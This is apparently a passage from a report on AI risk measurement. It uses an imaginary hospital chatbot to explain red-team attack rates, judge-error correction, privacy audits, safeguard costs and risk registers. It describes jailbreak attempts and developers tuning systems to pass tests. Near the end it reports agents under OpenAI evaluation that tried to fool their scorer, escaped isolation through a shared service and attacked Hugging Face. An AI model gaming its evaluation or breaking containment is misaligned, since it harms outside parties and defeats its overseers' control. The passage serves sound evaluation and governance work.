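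Serious incidents may also be too rare for a small study to detect the framework's effect. If 2% of organisations with a medical chatbot had a serious incident in a year, and adopting the framework halved this to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could get an answer sooner by studying an intermediate step. For example, they could randomly assign some hospitals to receive help with items 2.5 and 2.13, then give every hospital's red team a chatbot with known faults and count how many each team found. This would show whether the guidance improves tests, but not whether better tests protect patients.

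## From a test result to a risk decision

The hospital now has to decide whether to open its chatbot to all patients, and with what safeguards. The hospital, its attackers and all the figures in this case are imaginary.

In the threat model, the attacker is a member of the public with an ordinary patient account and no inside knowledge. The attacker wants to get dangerous medical advice from the hospital's chatbot and post it online as the hospital's own. Each attacker starts one conversation and makes one attempt. The hospital's red team makes 600 independent attempts of this kind, and a language model judge flags 12 of the answers (2%) as dangerous.

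### Correcting for the judge's errors

To find the judge's error rates, a pharmacist labels 500 other answers by hand. The judge flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and four of the 400 harmless ones, so its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. The judge-error formula then gives:

(0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.011, or 1.1%

About six of the 12 flags are probably false alarms.

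The 1.1% is uncertain because the red team made only 600 attempts and because the pharmacist labelled only 500 answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine both sources of error in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + a²T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)²

Here p is the reported rate, a is the corrected rate, and n is the number of attempts. T and F are the judge's true and false positive rates, which the pharmacist estimated from m₁ dangerous and m₀ harmless answers. With Lee and colleagues' small adjustments for limited samples, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 3.0%. It includes zero because a false positive rate of 2% would account for all 12 flags, and that rate is consistent with four false alarms in 400 harmless answers.

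In a test this small, the pharmacist could read all 600 answers, which would take ten hours at a minute each. If seven were dangerous, the interval would run from about 0.5% to 2.4%. That is narrower than the corrected interval, for little more work than labelling the 500 answers. The correction is more useful for automated tests with many thousands of attempts.

The pharmacist also needs 100 dangerous answers to measure the true positive rate. At a failure rate of 1.1%, the pharmacist would have to read about 9,000 of the chatbot's answers to find them, so the hospital would probably take them from a deliberately unsafe copy. The judge may make different mistakes on that copy's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured T − F for one judge on biology questions and got 0.53 for one model's answers but 0.18 for another's. In one comparison, a correction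 that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

### From a rate to failures per month

The hospital expects 50,000 conversations a month and assumes that 0.1% of them will be attacks. That makes 50 attacks a month, of which 1.1%, or about 0.6, would succeed. The red team's test provides no information about the 0.1%, and the table shows how much the expected number of successful attacks depends on it.

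| Share of conversations that are attacks | Attacks per month | Failures per month at 1.1% | Failures per month at 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 500 | 5.6 | 15 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 11 | 30 |

The number of failures nearly triples from the best estimate to the top of the interval, but it increases by a factor of 200 from the first row to the last. The hospital would therefore learn more by finding out how often people attack than by running another 600 attempts.

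Based on figures from a real service, 0.1% could be too low. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two pilots of a chatbot that answers questions about government services. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), users asked about 26,500 questions and made 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, or roughly one for every 52 questions. Its safeguards stopped all 508, but the count excludes any attack that nobody recognised. People who volunteer for a pilot may also be more likely to experiment than patients who want an appointment.

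The estimate also assumes that attackers try only once. If each made ten independent attempts, about five a month would succeed instead of 0.6.

It also excludes patients who get dangerous advice without attacking the chatbot. If that happened in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations, it would add five failures a month. Researchers at Duke University School of Medicine collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that patients' questions look nothing like the exam-style questions developers use for testing. They also warn of answers that are technically correct but medically inappropriate because they lack context. The hospital needs a separate test and estimate for these failures.

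### The privacy result

For the privacy audit, the hospital's testers run the attack on 2,000 messages from the training data and 2,000 that they held out. They flag 80 of the first group and two of the second as training data, a true positive rate of 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Suppose a thief has stolen 100,000 health messages from a translation app. Patients had sent 1,000 of them to the hospital, which used them to train a model. The thief's attack would correctly flag 40 messages as training data and wrongly flag 99, so about 29% of the flags would be right.

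For a patient whose message the thief flags, the apparent probability of being in the training data rises from 1% to 29%. That is weak grounds for an accusation but could be enough for a scam. A thief who sent fake hospital bills to all 139 people would reach 40 real patients, compared with one or two if the thief had picked the 139 at random. The attack is much worse at ruling people out. It misses 960 of the 1,000 patients, and the probability for an unflagged person falls only from 1% to 0.96%.

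The hospital's 29% figure is uncertain because the false positive rate is based on only two false alarms. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.01% to 0.36%, so the share of the thief's flags that are correct could range from 77% down to 10%. The testers also had the chatbot's word probabilities, which the hospital does not have to make public.

Published results for medical models vary widely. Nemecek and colleagues found little leakage from the model they tested. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that, with the same base model and a false positive rate of 1%, a simple attack found 4.2% of the training texts from one medical data set and 26.6% from another. A hospital therefore has to audit its own model.

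### Choosing a safeguard

The hospital is considering a filter that would stop 90% of attacks but also interrupt 1% of harmless conversations. At 50 attacks a month, it would stop 45 and interrupt about 500 patients, so only 8% of its interventions would be correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that if 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of interventions by a defence with these rates are correct. It recommends stating the assumed share of attacks when reporting such a figure.

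To decide whether the filter is worth its cost, the hospital needs to estimate the harm in dollars. Suppose it guesses that one dangerous answer in 50 leads to a serious injury after the attacker posts it, and values preventing an injury at $1 million. Without the filter, it would expect 6.7 dangerous answers and 0.13 injuries a year, a loss of about $135,000. The filter would prevent 90% of that loss, or about $121,000, and cost $40,000 a year, including staff time for the interrupted conversations.

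The filter is therefore worth buying if 0.1% of conversations are attacks, but not if only 0.01% are, because it would then prevent a loss of only $12,000. It breaks even at about 16 attacks a month. The hospital needs only good evidence of whether attacks are above or below that number, which it could get from the logs of a limited launch. But if only one dangerous answer in 500 led to an injury, the break-even point would be about 165 attacks a month, and the hospital has no test that could show which guess about the injury rate is right.

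### The entry in the risk register

A risk register is a list in which an organisation records its risks and what it is doing about them. The hospital, which decides to buy the filter, might enter its two results like this:

| Field | Dangerous advice | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Someone with an ordinary account gets dangerous advice and posts it, and a patient follows it | A thief with stolen messages learns who the hospital's patients are and sends them scams |
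| Evidence | 12 flags in 600 attempts; corrected rate 1.1% (0% to 3.0%) | Attack flagged 80 of 2,000 training messages and 2 of 2,000 others |
| Likelihood | 0.6 answers a month if 0.1% of conversations are attacks; plausible range 0 to 30 | Number of attackers unknown; about 40 patients flagged in an attack on 1,000 |
| Severity | High: death or serious injury | Moderate, but high for stigmatised conditions |
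| Owner | Chief medical officer | Chief information officer |
| Treatment | Filter, at $40,000 a year | Hide word probabilities; retrain with fewer passes over the data |
| Remaining risk | 0.06 answers a month; plausible range 0 to 3 | Unknown until the next audit |
| Triggers for a new test | New model, instructions or filter; new public jailbreak; over 100 recognised attacks in a month; any confirmed dangerous answer | Any retraining; stronger published attack; theft of patient messages |

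The estimate of the remaining risk of dangerous advice assumes that the filter stops attacks that fool the chatbot as often as it stops attacks that don't. That may be optimistic, because wording that fools the chatbot might also fool the filter.

The template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) includes fields for likelihood, impact, owner and response, and an exposure rating that combines likelihood and impact. It has no fields for evidence or triggers, but an organisation can keep that information in a longer risk detail record, which NIST suggests for assumptions and assessment results.

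NIST distinguishes risk appetite, the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take, from risk tolerance, which is narrower and easier to measure. For example, an organisation's appetite might be that email should work for most of the day, while its tolerance might be that email should not fail for more than five minutes during core hours. The hospital's board might tolerate one dangerous answer a year caused by attacks. With the filter, the hospital expects 0.7 a year at 50 attacks a month, but it would expect 1.8, which is over the limit, if the attack success rate were at the top of its interval. The chief medical officer would have to tell the board that the test cannot yet show whether the chatbot meets the board's limit.

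The risk owner needs the power to act on such a result. NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM [enterprise risk management] and Governance Oversight* (2025) says that a risk owner must have accountability and authority, and that the risk register should identify the person as well as the role. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, the public record for the UK government's chatbot, lists the Director of Products and Services as its senior responsible owner. At the hospital, the head of the red team would be a poor choice of owner if only an executive could take the chatbot offline.

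### How the entry reaches senior management

In October 2026 NIST published a draft revision of SP 800-221, its guidance on reporting technology risks to an organisation's leaders, for comment until 7 December. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, explains how risk registers for individual systems feed into an enterprise risk profile, a ranked list of the most significant risks to the whole organisation. In the current version, NIST's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2023), leaders use the profile to decide which risks to address, where to spend money and who is responsible. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) says the draft covers "super intelligence" along with cybersecurity, privacy and other fields, and helps organisations describe all these risks in financial, mission and reputational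 terms.

The *Staging* report describes the steps in between. Risk managers combine the registers, give each entry an identifier that links it to its source, and convert the entries to a common format. They then merge duplicates and rank what is left. The hospital's chatbot entries would join those for its patient records and pharmacy software, and the hospital would then weigh the most serious against risks such as fire and staff shortages.

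Each step can remove information the board needs. A manager who converts everything to high, medium or low would lose the range from 0 to 30 failures a month. A manager who reports only an expected loss of $135,000 a year would leave out that the loss would be about $13,000 if 0.01% of conversations were attacks and $2.7 million if 2% were. The board would need to know the assumed share of attacks to use the figure sensibly. NIST advises organisations to keep the original entries available to any manager who wants to check them.

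### Tuning the system to the test

If developers saw the attack goals, they could block the ones that produced the seven or so dangerous answers. The same 600 attempts would then produce no failures, but 600 new ones might still produce about seven.

Developers can also tune a system to get fewer flags from the judge. About half of the judge's 12 flags were false alarms, perhaps because harmless answers mentioned overdoses. If the developers trained the chatbot to word those answers differently, the reported rate would fall from 2% to about 1%, although the chatbot would give dangerous advice as often as before. The judge's false positive rate would then be close to zero, but if the hospital still corrected for the old false positive rate of 1%, it would conclude that the chatbot never fails.

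Keeping the attack goals secret does not prevent this, so the pharmacist has to label a fresh sample of answers after every significant change. Fiedler likewise recommends checking the judge on each model separately before relying on a correction.

### When the tested team controls the test

A team that tests its own product can also choose which results to report. Suppose the chatbot's developers run five tests of 100 attempts each, and the true failure rate is 1.1%. Each test has about a 32% chance of finding no failures, so there is an 86% chance that at least one of the five finds none. If the developers report only that test, its result will be real but will mislead the executives. Someone outside the team should therefore decide in advance how many tests to run and send all the results to the risk's owner.

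Outside testers can be independent in some respects and not in others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to fix the problem.

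METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data. Because METR published these conditions, readers can judge how independent the work was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months.

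### When one score hides severe cases

An attack success rate counts every failure equally. A chatbot that gave seven rude answers in 600 attempts would have a rate of 1.2%, and so would one that gave six rude answers and one answer that gave a fatal dose.

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected loss, but doesn't show how large a single loss could be. An expected loss of $135,000 a year could come from a $1 million injury about every seven years, or from a $135 million disaster once in 1,000 years. The hospital could pay for the first out of its budget, but the second might force it to close. The board may also never hear about very rare risks, because NIST's *Staging* report allows managers to leave them out. The same report mentions the maximum foreseeable loss as another way to present a risk. The hospital could report that figure beside the expected loss, and tell the board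 about any failure that could kill someone, however rare.

### Harm caused by tests

During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, and did real damage. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared service for installing software. About 700 took part in the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that a flaw in the evaluation had made impossible. The agents were trying to fool the software that scored them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

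The hospital's chatbot only writes text, so its red team is unlikely to cause anything similar. But automated attackers with access to the hospital's network could reach real patient records, staff could put a deliberately unsafe copy of the chatbot online by mistake, and a thief could steal the messages that testers copied for the privacy audit. The hospital could reduce these risks by testing a disconnected copy with invented patient records, although this would miss weaknesses in the connections between the real systems. It should also check that the copy is disconnected, since OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation through a service they were allowed to use. Any test that must run on live systems needs its own entry in the risk register and an owner who can stop it.
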